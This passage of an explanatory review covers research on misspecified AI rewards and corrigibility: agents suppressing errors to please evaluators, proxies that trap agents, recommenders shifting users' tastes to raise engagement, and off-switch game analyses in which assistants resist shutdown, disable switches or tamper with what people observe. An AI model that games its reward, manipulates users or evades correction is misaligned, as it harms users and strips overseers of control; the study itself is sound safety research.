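Engineers could try to model what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues did this in four versions of their examples, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. It produced the best policy in three, whereas standard training had produced it in none, though they attributed one of the three to luck. Even with unlimited judgements from the evaluator, several scoring rules can fit equally well. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average of the two values. A rule that gives an enormous reward to success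 with errors suppressed would fit those choices, and a system that maximised it would suppress errors every time.

In the NumPy example, the judgements do provide enough information to infer the scores. Lang and colleagues prove that in such cases a small mistake about the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred scores. But someone still has to find out what each evaluator believes, which differs from person to person.

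### Rewarding a step as if it were the goal

Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables if she likes them, and look for a healthier ice cream if she doesn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a system can go badly wrong when it learns to reward means as if they were ends.

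Their example has three states. An ordinary state brings a reward of 0, an unpleasant step brings −1, and the goal brings a large reward M. In each period, an agent that tries to move on from the ordinary state reaches the unpleasant step with a small probability ε. From there it can stay or go to the goal, and after the goal it returns to the ordinary state.

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 periods in the ordinary state for every one at the step and one at the goal, so its average reward is (100 − 1)/102 ≈ 0.97. Suppose the learned reward for the step is 1 instead of −1, a hundredth of the reward for the goal. Under this proxy, moving on brings an average of 101/102 ≈ 0.99, but staying at the step brings 1. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays at the step forever, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible.

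The mistake arises naturally because people choose things partly for what they lead to. The value of a state is the reward a person can expect from then on, relative to the long-run average. In the example, the step's value is 97 above the ordinary state's and the goal's is 99 above it, so someone who chose by value would rank the step almost level with the goal.

Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it equals

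(1 − β) × reward + β × value,

with β above 0 and at most 1. (This β is unrelated to the discount on future rewards.) With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a β of just over 0.02 is enough to keep the agent at the step. Their first theorem is that any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however slight, produces the worst possible average once M is large enough and ε small enough.

They also prove that a common way of learning rewards can completely conflate reward with value. They suppose that people compare single steps from the same starting point and judge each by the value of the state it leads to. Engineers who fit a reward function as though people had judged only the reward received, using unlimited data linking all the states, then recover value plus a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the agent then gets stuck at the step whenever M is above about 1.01. Longer comparisons produce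 a mixture of reward and value.

Engineers often reward progress on purpose to speed up learning, which can cause the same problem. In a 1998 experiment that Marklund and colleagues describe, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal without reaching it. The form of reward shaping that Ng and colleagues analysed avoids this by taking each bonus away one period later, whereas the proxy in the three-state example lets the agent keep every bonus.

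The example is so sensitive because the agent cannot return often to the high-reward state, and it can stay indefinitely in a state that has high value but a reward well below average. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) found something similar when they trained an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. The agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key, and reaching the goal ends the game. The learned reward favoured the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

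Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. A system that learned to treat each short success as a reward would get no further reward once the patient recovered, so it could earn more by setting one-minute exercises indefinitely. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the researchers say that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases. A provider could also notice the endless exercises and fix the system. The argument for a general remedy is that the next version might get stuck at a different step.

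### Making people easier to satisfy

A recommender can also raise engagement by changing a person's preferences, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. A site may have far more videos for one taste, or people with strong tastes may watch more than people with mild ones. Maximising engagement over months therefore favours moving people towards such tastes.

Changing a person's preferences can make a model of them more accurate without improving the model. Suppose a viewer values thrillers one point above comedies and picks them 73 per cent of the time. A model that always predicts a thriller is right 73 per cent of the time. If watching many thrillers widens the gap to three points, the same model is right 95 per cent of the time, because the viewer now picks thrillers that often.

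Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a recommender's incentive to shift users' tastes in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented tastes as points on a circle and started a group of users near 130 degrees. Users chose more predictably when their tastes were near 80 degrees, and most predictably near 270, so a recommender could get more engagement from users with those tastes. Users also shifted their tastes towards what they expected the site to offer.

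The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise total engagement over time. They scored the items users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at that moment, by their tastes at the start, and by the tastes they would have developed if the site had made random recommendations. A third recommender maximised the sum of the three scores over time.

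| Recommender's target | Current tastes | Starting tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term sum of all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender had the highest engagement, which is the only one of these figures that a company would normally see. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. The recommender that maximised immediate engagement also shifted users' tastes, but less, so a short horizon reduces the problem without removing it.

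The third recommender's high scores on the last two measures are weak evidence that it was good for anyone, because the researchers had trained it on those measures. Neither baseline is clearly the right one, either. A person who discovers jazz through a site and comes to love it would count as badly served if judged by their starting tastes. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes. They treat departures from the baselines as a reason to look more closely, and do not want a system that tries to freeze people's tastes.

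No company can observe its users' real tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past recommendations and choices. They used it to train and score new recommenders before anyone used them. The model correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But it overestimated the unpenalised recommender, the one that changed people most, by more than any other, putting its total across the three measures at 7.17 when the true total was 3.36.

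Carroll and colleagues tested all of this on simulated users, in a setting they chose so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive. They also gave their model the correct rule for how tastes turn into choices, although it still worked fairly well with a somewhat wrong rule. The simulation shows that the incentive can affect what a recommender does, but not how strong the effect is on real sites.

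### How much a very capable system would need to be told

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, the researchers behind the three-state example, later asked how much information designers would have to put into a proxy to make it safe for an extremely capable agent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) covers rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brought them about. It assumes that designers fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly what each of its possible policies would lead to and picks the policy that does best by the proxy.

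They measure catastrophe against two baselines. In one, an agent follows a policy chosen with no information about the world or about what anyone wants. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. In the other, a fully capable agent maximises an arbitrary reward function and might rearrange the world into something nobody values. An outcome is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two baselines, so the danger comes from the agent's competence.

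Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D(V, q).

V is the safety threshold. The number q is the average true reward from maximising the best arbitrary reward function, plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probabilities are. Each outcome has a probability that an agent that knew its environment would bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might be in. The number p is the highest of these averages.

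Marklund and colleagues argue that the minimum is extremely large for a realistic agent, such as one that writes and runs the software for an electricity grid. Describing one outcome in full might take terabytes, and the designers would have to describe millions or billions of safe outcomes because most outcomes are unattainable.

The formula gives such figures only for extreme inputs. If V is 0.5 and q is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the minimum is then 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is smaller than many photo files. D grows only with the logarithm of 1/q, so D would reach terabytes only if q were smaller than 1 divided by 2 to the power of a trillion. A q that small may be reasonable if almost every possible arrangement of the world is worthless. But nobody has measured q or p for a real system, and describing one outcome completely can take far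 more information than picking out some safe outcome.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned that one blackout was bad would learn nothing about a blackout a minute longer. In a second version, the agent generalises perfectly within known groups of outcomes and not at all between them. The minimum then depends on how attainable each group is. Marklund and colleagues expect the groups to be about as hard to attain as single outcomes, but this also assumes that similar outcomes are attainable in the same circumstances. Real preferences have far more structure than either version allows, and a few general facts about what people need to stay alive would rule out many outcomes at once.

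No real system knows its environment completely and searches every possible policy. The paper also does not settle what happens with systems whose training has stopped, since these do not explicitly maximise anything once in use. Its result is best read as a limit that a system may approach as it gets better at maximising a fixed target.

### When a proxy is harmless

Each of these results suggests conditions under which a company could safely maximise a proxy. One such condition is a limit on optimisation. The viewer who starts at a = 2 is no worse off as long as the system stops by a = 8. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* includes a general result of this kind, called Goldilocks' Law. It applies whenever some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. However few bits the designers provide, some proxy that uses no more than that many bits does better than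 the harmless, uninformed baseline, if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to uninformed behaviour. The theorem proves that a suitable proxy and penalty exist, but the designers still have to find them. A company that could not see welfare would not know from the viewer's log whether a had reached 5, 8 or 9.

A proxy is also harmless while the things it omits rise with it or stay the same. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, raising one attribute requires lowering another only once the available room is used up. If the viewer starts with 2 units of enjoyment, 2 of rest and 6 unused, the system can raise enjoyment to 8 without reducing rest, and welfare rises from 1.39 to 2.77. A site might make this kind of gain by fixing slow loading or improving its search. Once the 6 unused units are gone, enjoyment can rise further only if rest falls.

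Past correlation is a poor guide to when this will happen. Suppose a site has only operated at a = 1, 2, 3 and 4, with the viewer's other units going to rest. In its records, the correlation between enjoyment and welfare is 0.95 and average welfare over those four points is 2.80, yet a system that maximised enjoyment would push welfare below −2. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a correlated proxy is "hackable" if maximising it yields less true reward than the reference policy under which the correlation holds. The site's enjoyment measure fits this definition. The paper proves that rewards repaired with its feedback-based method are not hackable in this sense.

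*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system against every proxy that correlates strongly enough with the true reward, instead of against a single proxy. The true reward correlates perfectly with itself, so it is always in that set, and a policy that does acceptably under the whole set also does acceptably under the true reward. But someone has to decide how strong the correlation must be without being able to observe the true reward directly.

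Updating the target also helps if the checks are frequent enough and the system does not interfere with them. Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual updating would avert the catastrophes in their model. Updating can also fail for the same reasons as the original target. An operator who uses a log to check whether the viewer is rested can reward a system for hiding tiredness. A viewer whose tastes the system has already changed may tell the operator that nothing needs correcting. The operator could at least ask viewers what they want before they use a new recommender, then compare those answers with what they say later.

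## Systems that stay uncertain about what the person wants

A system that maximises a fixed target has no reason to accept a new one, because switching would lower its score on the old one. The main theoretical remedy is to make the person's own reward function the target without telling the system what that function is. The system then has to treat whatever it has learned about the function as a guess, and the person's objections become evidence about whether the guess is right.

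*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a game between a person and a robot, now called an assistance game. Both players receive the person's reward, but at the start only the person knows what it is. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as acting alone. In an assistance game, as *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) points out, the person has a reason to act in ways that show the robot what they want, because the robot can then help more. Someone making an omelette might take out the eggs before the onions, since many dishes start with onions and the robot could not easily tell from them which dish the person was making.

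People seem to do this anyway. In a user study in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), participants did better on a shared task with an assistance-game robot than with one that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and they generally preferred it. Many said they behaved similarly with both robots. One said she always picked the ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes fastest. But she knew which recipe she wanted, while the late-night viewer may not know what sort of evening would be good for them.

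### Why a system would let someone switch it off

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a minimal case in which a robot is considering one action, which has value U to the person. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

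Suppose an assistant is considering stopping the viewer's film at half past midnight. It estimates a probability of 0.6 that this is worth +4, because the viewer would be glad of the sleep, and 0.4 that it is worth −5, because it would spoil an evening the viewer valued. (The numbers are invented.) Its options are worth:

- stopping the film without asking: 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4
- doing nothing: 0
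- asking a viewer who knows the answer: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4

The same reasoning works for any action. A person who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the result is always the larger of U and 0. That is at least as good as acting and at least as good as doing nothing in every case, so it is at least as good on average. The advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

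the smaller of (average gain from good cases) and (average loss avoided in bad cases),

which is the smaller of 2.4 and 2.0 here. It is above zero whenever the system gives some probability to both a good and a bad result.

The viewer's veto is valuable because it depends on U. If lightning cut the power on half of evenings regardless of what the viewer wanted, waiting to see whether it struck would be worth half of 0.4, or 0.2.

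A system can be too uncertain about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence warrants defers more but produces less value, because it becomes bad at choosing which action to propose. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When the person makes mistakes

If the viewer gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth

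(1 − e) × 2.4 − e × 2.0 = 2.4 − 4.4e.

This is more than 0.4 only when e is below about 0.45. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. In their main model of human error, people make random mistakes, but serious ones less often. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of error and any belief the robot might have, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

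The late-night viewer's mistakes are systematic. Let f be the chance that the viewer refuses to stop when stopping would be good for them, and g the chance that they agree to stop when stopping would be bad for them. Asking is then worth 2.4 − 2.4f − 2.0g. If the viewer never agrees to a bad stop but refuses a good one nine times in ten, asking is worth 0.24, and by this calculation it is better to stop the film without asking.

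That conclusion gives no weight to a competent adult's right to choose a bedtime, unless the designer includes that right in U. It also depends on the assistant's estimate of f, and the assistant may not be able to learn f from behaviour alone.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) asked in *Should Robots be Obedient?* when a robot should disobey a person who gives it a series of orders. A robot with a correct model can infer what the person wants from many orders and then ignore the occasional mistaken one. They proved that such a robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and that always obeying is best only if the person never errs. When the person errs more often, the robot eventually gains more from disobeying but takes longer to learn enough to do so.

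### When the model leaves out the truth

These results assume that the person's real reward function is among the ones the system considers. Suppose the viewer can watch nothing, a forty-minute episode or a two-hour film, and the assistant assumes that the viewer's reward is the number of minutes watched multiplied by some weight. A positive weight makes the film best and a negative weight makes watching nothing best, so the episode is never the single best choice. If the viewer asks for the episode because they want some entertainment and some sleep, the assistant has to treat the request as a mistake.

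Milli and colleagues simulated this kind of error by giving robots too few or too many features for describing the person's preferences. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. When the robots instead had irrelevant extra features, they obeyed more and still did better than they would have by always obeying. This supports giving a system a wider set of possible preferences than seems necessary.

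In one proposed test, the robot obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in the simulation, and checks whether its model, fitted to each order alone, would have chosen the same action. If the model would often have chosen differently, it is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. The test improved results when the model was missing features and made them no worse in the long run when it wasn't.

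*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error the test would miss. Suppose the assistant's only action is "play something", which it always carries out by playing a thriller. The viewer plays a quiet programme every night to fall asleep. The assistant records each of these choices as "play something" and predicts it perfectly, so it passes the test and starts playing thrillers.

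Carey's main example is a programming error. A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty system then values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever it learns about θ. In half of these cases, or 5 per cent overall, θ is 1 and the person loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95 per cent of cases can contribute at most 1.9, because no outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever strategy the person uses.

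Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty system still calculates that continuing is better. If engineers hard-wire the system to obey the command, the person can order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys. This arrangement is worth 1 in 90 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest. But the original problem returns if the system can avoid the situation in which the command works. Carey therefore wanted a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately, and a system with no incentive to remove it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach, with a separate penalty tied to whether the off switch still works.

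### When the system has finished learning

Deference also fades when nothing is wrong with the code. As the assistant becomes more confident that the viewer would welcome the stop, it gains less by asking and tolerates fewer mistakes in the answer:

| Probability that the stop is good | Value of acting | Value of an informed veto | Error rate below which asking wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 45% |
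| 0.80 | 2.20 | 3.20 | 24% |
| 0.95 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1% |

If an assistant is justifiably confident about what the viewer wants, the viewer loses little when it stops asking. Yudkowsky's objection, the problem of fully updated deference, concerns unjustified confidence. Suppose an assistant's only hypotheses are that the viewer wants more comedies, more thrillers or more documentaries. It asks questions and accepts corrections until it is confident that the viewer wants thrillers. If the viewer then says they want to go to bed, the assistant has no hypothesis that fits.

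Such a system may resist being switched off even before it has finished learning. If it expects to learn what the person wants by watching them, it may do better by staying on and acting on what it learns than by letting someone switch it off now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted a version of this problem. In their game, the robot's only source of information is the person's decision, but a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those, and then decide.

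Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange on this between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped develop assistance games. Russell replied that a system becomes certain of something terrible only if its designers gave zero probability to everything better. He said a system that starts with a weak prior, spread over many possible reward functions, would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He added that if the prior excluded the true function but included one that was 0.1 per cent different, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the best possible result, probably far more than they could achieve on their own.

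Yudkowsky answered that a system stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. It then maximises the average of the remaining possibilities. He expects this average to be far from human values for any learning rule people currently know how to state.

Russell's figure of 99.9 per cent measures the difference by how much welfare people lose, so the reply works only if the model's errors cause little loss of welfare. An error that looks small in the model can cause a large loss. When the system maximised enjoyment and ignored rest, leaving out that one term made the viewer's welfare fall without limit. A weak prior helps if one of its hypotheses includes rest, but not if all of them are about film genres, even if there are a million.

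Wide priors are becoming practical in some settings. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a method that gave effective help in the video game *Minecraft* with more than 10^400 possible goals. Even a set that large may leave out the person's real goal, and if the goal is included, observing the person may not distinguish it from others that fit the same behaviour.

Yudkowsky and Russell also disagree about how to build such a system. Engineers train most current AI by adjusting a neural network until it scores well, and Astral Codex Ten notes that this process has no obvious place to insert uncertainty about a person's reward. Russell agrees that this is true of deep learning but thinks future systems may combine deep learning with methods that engineers can program more directly.

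### When the person cannot see the relevant fact

In the original off-switch game the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed that assumption. In their main example, an assistant has obtained some code to delete files from a person's computer. The person knows which operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which type of code it has. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

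| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best by saying yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without permission, even though the person never errs and both want the same thing.

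Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always defer if the person's information includes everything useful in its own, and never needs to defer if the reverse is true. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best assistant always asks when the person can read only the first digit of the version number, and the average payoff is 1. When the person can read the whole number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises to 1.33. Letting the assistant send a few more messages can also make it ask less often.

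How often a system defers is a poor measure of how well it serves someone. But these averages assume the assistant has a correct model. A designer who doubts the model might reasonably accept an average of 1 to keep the person in control.

Garber and colleagues also considered a person who infers nothing about the code from the assistant's decision to ask. Giving this person more information can lower the average, so a helpful assistant may have a reason to keep them less informed. They report a similar result from *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), in which an assistant can have an incentive to tamper with what the person observes.

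The viewer can feel how tired they are, and the assistant may have a record of how the viewer rated the morning after every late film. If neither knows how tonight's film will affect the viewer tomorrow, they can decide who should guess, but deferring to the other will not tell them the answer.

### What a correction can convey

A person who knows exactly what they want may still be unable to communicate it. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and each has one more to place. The person wants both remaining blocks at the side. The robot assigns only a 20 per cent probability to this, and 80 per cent to the person wanting one at the side and one on top.

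The person wants both blocks at the side and puts the first one there. A robot that reads the move literally assumes that someone with this goal would always make it, and that someone who wanted one block at the side and one on top would make it half the time. Its estimate that the person wants both at the side rises from 0.2 to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third, so it puts its own block on top. If the person had put theirs on top, the robot would have put its block at the side. Either way they build the wrong shape, and this happens whenever the robot starts out giving the wrong goal a probability above two-thirds.

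A robot that reads the move as a deliberate signal does better. Someone who wanted a block on top could have placed one there, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the person wants the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that a robot reasoning this way identifies the right goal in one step when every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. Their proof assumes that the person always chooses the best signal, and they tested the reasoning by calculation on the block example, without human participants.

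Inner states are harder to signal than shapes. A viewer can correct an assistant only about things they notice, understand and can report. They may notice at once that a film is dull, but not that a month of sleeping too little has made them irritable, or they may notice the irritability and blame work. Even if they suspect the films are the cause, they may have no way to tell the assistant because the only controls are "play" and "skip".

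A system that overestimates how likely its user is to complain will mistake silence for approval. Suppose an assistant starts with a 40 per cent estimate that a new schedule is harming the user. It assumes that the user would complain about a harmful schedule in 80 per cent of weeks and never about a harmless one. One quiet week lowers its estimate to 12 per cent. If the user would in fact notice the harm and complain in only 10 per cent of weeks, the estimate should have fallen only to 38 per cent. More quiet weeks will make the assistant confident enough to stop asking, although each one is only weak evidence that the schedule is harmless.

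Asking the viewer avoids waiting for a complaint, but it carries a penalty. Garber and colleagues assume that answers carry no penalty, and they cite a 2022 result by Freedman and Gleave that the main conclusions of the off-switch game depend on this assumption. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes one penalty when the system asks and another when the person steps in to check. For the film at half past midnight, asking an informed viewer is worthwhile as long as the two penalties total less than 2.0. If they total 0.5, the assistant should stop asking once it is 90 per cent confident. An assistant with a bad model can reach that confidence too early, as Yudkowsky argued.

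A person's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. Astral Codex Ten's writer admits to sometimes wanting something when it has a pleasant name and strongly opposing it when it has an unpleasant one. "Shall I help you get an early night?" and "Shall I cut off your film?" describe the same action. Suppose the viewer says yes to the first question 90 per cent of the time and no to the second 90 per cent of the time, whether or not stopping the film would be good for them. Asking the first question is then worth 0.36 and asking the second 0.04, both less than the 0.4 from acting without asking.

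The assistant could ask both questions, and would usually get one yes and one no. If it knew how the wording affected the viewer, it would still estimate a 60 per cent chance that the stop is good.

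## How well inner states can be measured

An assistant can ask the late-night viewer about sleep, but anyone checking its model of the viewer has to decide how far to trust the answer, or find something better to check the model against. YouTube checked its predictions against viewers' star ratings. For a model of someone's welfare, the main candidates are the person's own reports, outward signs such as smiles, and recordings of brain activity.

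### How consistent people's reports are

Many surveys use a single question about life as a whole, such as how satisfied people are with it on a scale from 0 to 10. In momentary sampling, a phone prompts people several times a day to report how they feel right then. In the day reconstruction method, people go back over a day and report how they felt during each part of it.

In 2008 the economists Alan Krueger and David Schkade published a study in which they interviewed 229 women twice, two weeks apart. The women's two answers about life satisfaction had a correlation of 0.59, where 1 means the answers rose and fell together exactly and 0 means they were unrelated. A measure of feelings built from the women's accounts of a day had a correlation of 0.64. Longer questionnaires can give more consistent results. When the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues introduced a scale of five statements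 about life satisfaction in 1985, students' scores two months apart had a correlation of 0.82.

A correlation of 0.59 is adequate for comparing large groups, as Krueger and Schkade argued, but poor for judging one person. Suppose that answers on the 0 to 10 scale have a standard deviation of 2, and that 59 per cent of their variance is stable. The error in one person's answer has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so a change from 6 to 7 could easily be noise. The error in the average of 400 people's answers has a standard deviation of only about 0.06 points.

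Some apparent measurement error may be real change, because a person's life can improve in two weeks. Consistent answers can also be inaccurate, as when someone always says 8 to avoid worrying the interviewer.

Earlier questions in a survey can also affect people's answers. The economist Angus Deaton studied daily polls of Americans during the financial crisis that began in 2008. Asking people about politics first lowered their average rating of their own lives by more than the worst of the crisis did.

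### Whether answers can be averaged

In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a different objection. Even if everyone uses the words in the same way, we don't know how much happier a "very happy" person is than a "pretty happy" one.

Suppose everyone in one town answers "pretty happy", while in another town half answer "very happy" and half "not too happy". If "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" are worth 1, 2 and 3, both towns average 2. If the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is twice as big as the step below it, the answers are worth 1, 2 and 4, and the second town is happier, averaging 2.5. If the lower step is twice as big as the upper one, they are worth 0, 2 and 3, and the second town is less happy, averaging 1.5.

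Economists often deal with this by assuming that happiness in each group follows a bell curve, and estimating the centre and spread of each curve from the answers. Bond and Lang showed that this fixes which group is happier on average only if the two spreads are exactly equal. Let X be a person's position on the bell curve, and suppose that the person's happiness is really e^X. Everyone stays in the same order and would give the same answer as before, but the top of the scale is stretched. Average happiness is now

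e^(centre + spread²/2).

A town with a centre of 1 and a spread of 1 has an average of 4.5. A town with a centre of 0.8 and a spread of 1.5 has an average of 6.9, although its centre is lower. If the town with the higher centre also has the larger spread, stretching the bottom of the scale far enough reverses the ranking instead. Bond and Lang reversed the standard results in all nine well-known areas of happiness research they examined, using transformations they considered plausible. They also tested whether different groups use the answers in the same way, and consistently found that the groups did not.

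One reply, developed by Le-Yu Chen and colleagues, is to compare medians. Stretching the scale does not change who is in the middle, so the first town's median stays higher. Medians work well for comparing how typical people are doing, but they don't measure how miserable the most miserable people are.

Another reply is that people seem to space their answers fairly evenly. In 2022, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald reported on tens of thousands of people they had followed in three countries. People who gave lower ratings were more likely to leave a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, and each point lower raised the chance of leaving by a roughly similar amount. This is good evidence that the ratings are meaningful, but it shows that each point marks an equal difference in feeling only if the chance of leaving also rises evenly with unhappiness.

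Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer proposed measuring happiness using the time people take to answer survey questions about it. Someone close to the border between "pretty happy" and "very happy" should hesitate, while someone far above it should answer quickly, so response times can indicate how far people are from the border. Their online survey found evidence against some of the usual assumptions about bell curves but broadly supported the conclusions economists had drawn using those assumptions.

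How much the objection matters depends on how the answers are used. A doctor who wants to know whether a patient feels better than last week needs only the order of the answers, provided the patient still uses the words the same way. A recommender needs the distances between answers to weigh making one viewer slightly happier against making another much less happy. A company that reports an average needs them too.

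### Pain in the moment and pain remembered

Kahneman distinguished instant utility from remembered utility, and his work with the physician Donald Redelmeier showed how far the two can diverge. In their 1996 study, patients having a colonoscopy rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute. Their later ratings of the whole procedure depended mainly on the worst moment and the last few minutes. The length of the procedure, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes, made almost no difference.

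Suppose a patient rates their pain 4, 6 and 7 in three successive minutes. The total is 17, and the average of the worst and last ratings is 7. If the doctor adds two milder minutes, rated 3 and 2, the total rises to 22 but the average of the worst and last ratings falls to 4.5. The patient has had more pain but may remember the procedure as less bad.

Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman tested this in a randomised trial of 682 colonoscopy patients, published in 2003. For half of them, the doctor briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients rated the pain in the final moments of the procedure at 1.7 on average, against 2.5 for the others, and rated the whole experience as less unpleasant, at 4.4 against 4.9. They were also somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy in later years.

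A model of these patients could be accurate about the pain they felt and wrong about the pain they remembered, or the reverse. Neither is obviously the right standard. The shorter procedure is better if we add up the pain minute by minute, but a less painful memory helps a patient who needs another examination to catch cancer early. A video site that asks for a rating at the end of each session is in effect measuring how people remember the session, and it could raise its ratings by saving a favourite clip for last, even if the rest of the session was dull.

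Momentary sampling avoids much of the problem with memory, but *AnnoSense* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that labelling a feeling can change it and that participants get tired of being asked. Participants may also ignore a prompt because they are busy or upset, so the data miss some of the moments a researcher most wants to know about.

### Smiles on a phone

Inferring people's inner states from signs a camera can record would avoid having to ask them questions, and Hibbard's proposal relied on such signs. *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being* (Poh, Liao and colleagues, December 2025), a Google study, tested the idea on 233 adults in the United States. An app recorded eight-second clips of each participant's face during the ten minutes after they unlocked their phone, producing 405,448 clips over a week. The participants had agreed to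 join a study of heart-rate measurement and did not know that anyone would study their smiles. They could delete any clip before uploading the rest.

A neural network estimated the probability that each face was smiling. Its output matched human labels on 90.8 per cent of test images, which shows that it recognises smiles but does not show that it recognises happiness. The researchers used the logarithm of the estimated probability as the intensity of the smile and subtracted each person's average.

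People smiled least on Mondays and most on Sundays, and this weekly pattern correlated at 0.92 with happiness in a national daily poll. On weekdays, smiling dipped at about 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. The daily rhythm correlated at 0.80 with results from an earlier study that used the day reconstruction method.

These correlations are high, but they are between averages. The first compares seven numbers, one for each day of the week, with seven numbers from other people in another survey. Anything that is higher at weekends, such as time spent with friends, would probably also do well. Here is an invented case in which two people's averages match perfectly:

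| | Monday | Thursday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's mood | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Ana's smiling | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben's mood | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben's smiling | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Average mood | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Average smiling | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The correlation between the averages is 1. But Ana smiles the same amount whatever her mood, and Ben smiles more on Sundays, perhaps because his children are at home, but feels no better then. Someone who used the averages to read Ana's face would learn nothing about how she felt.

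The evidence about individuals in the Google study is much weaker. People smiled slightly more on days when they walked more or got more light, and other research links both to better mood. Participants smiled more on the day they walked most than on the day they walked least, by about a quarter of a standard deviation of such differences. Sleep and screen time had no significant effect. The researchers did not compare each participant's smiles with their own reported mood, which would have been the most direct test.

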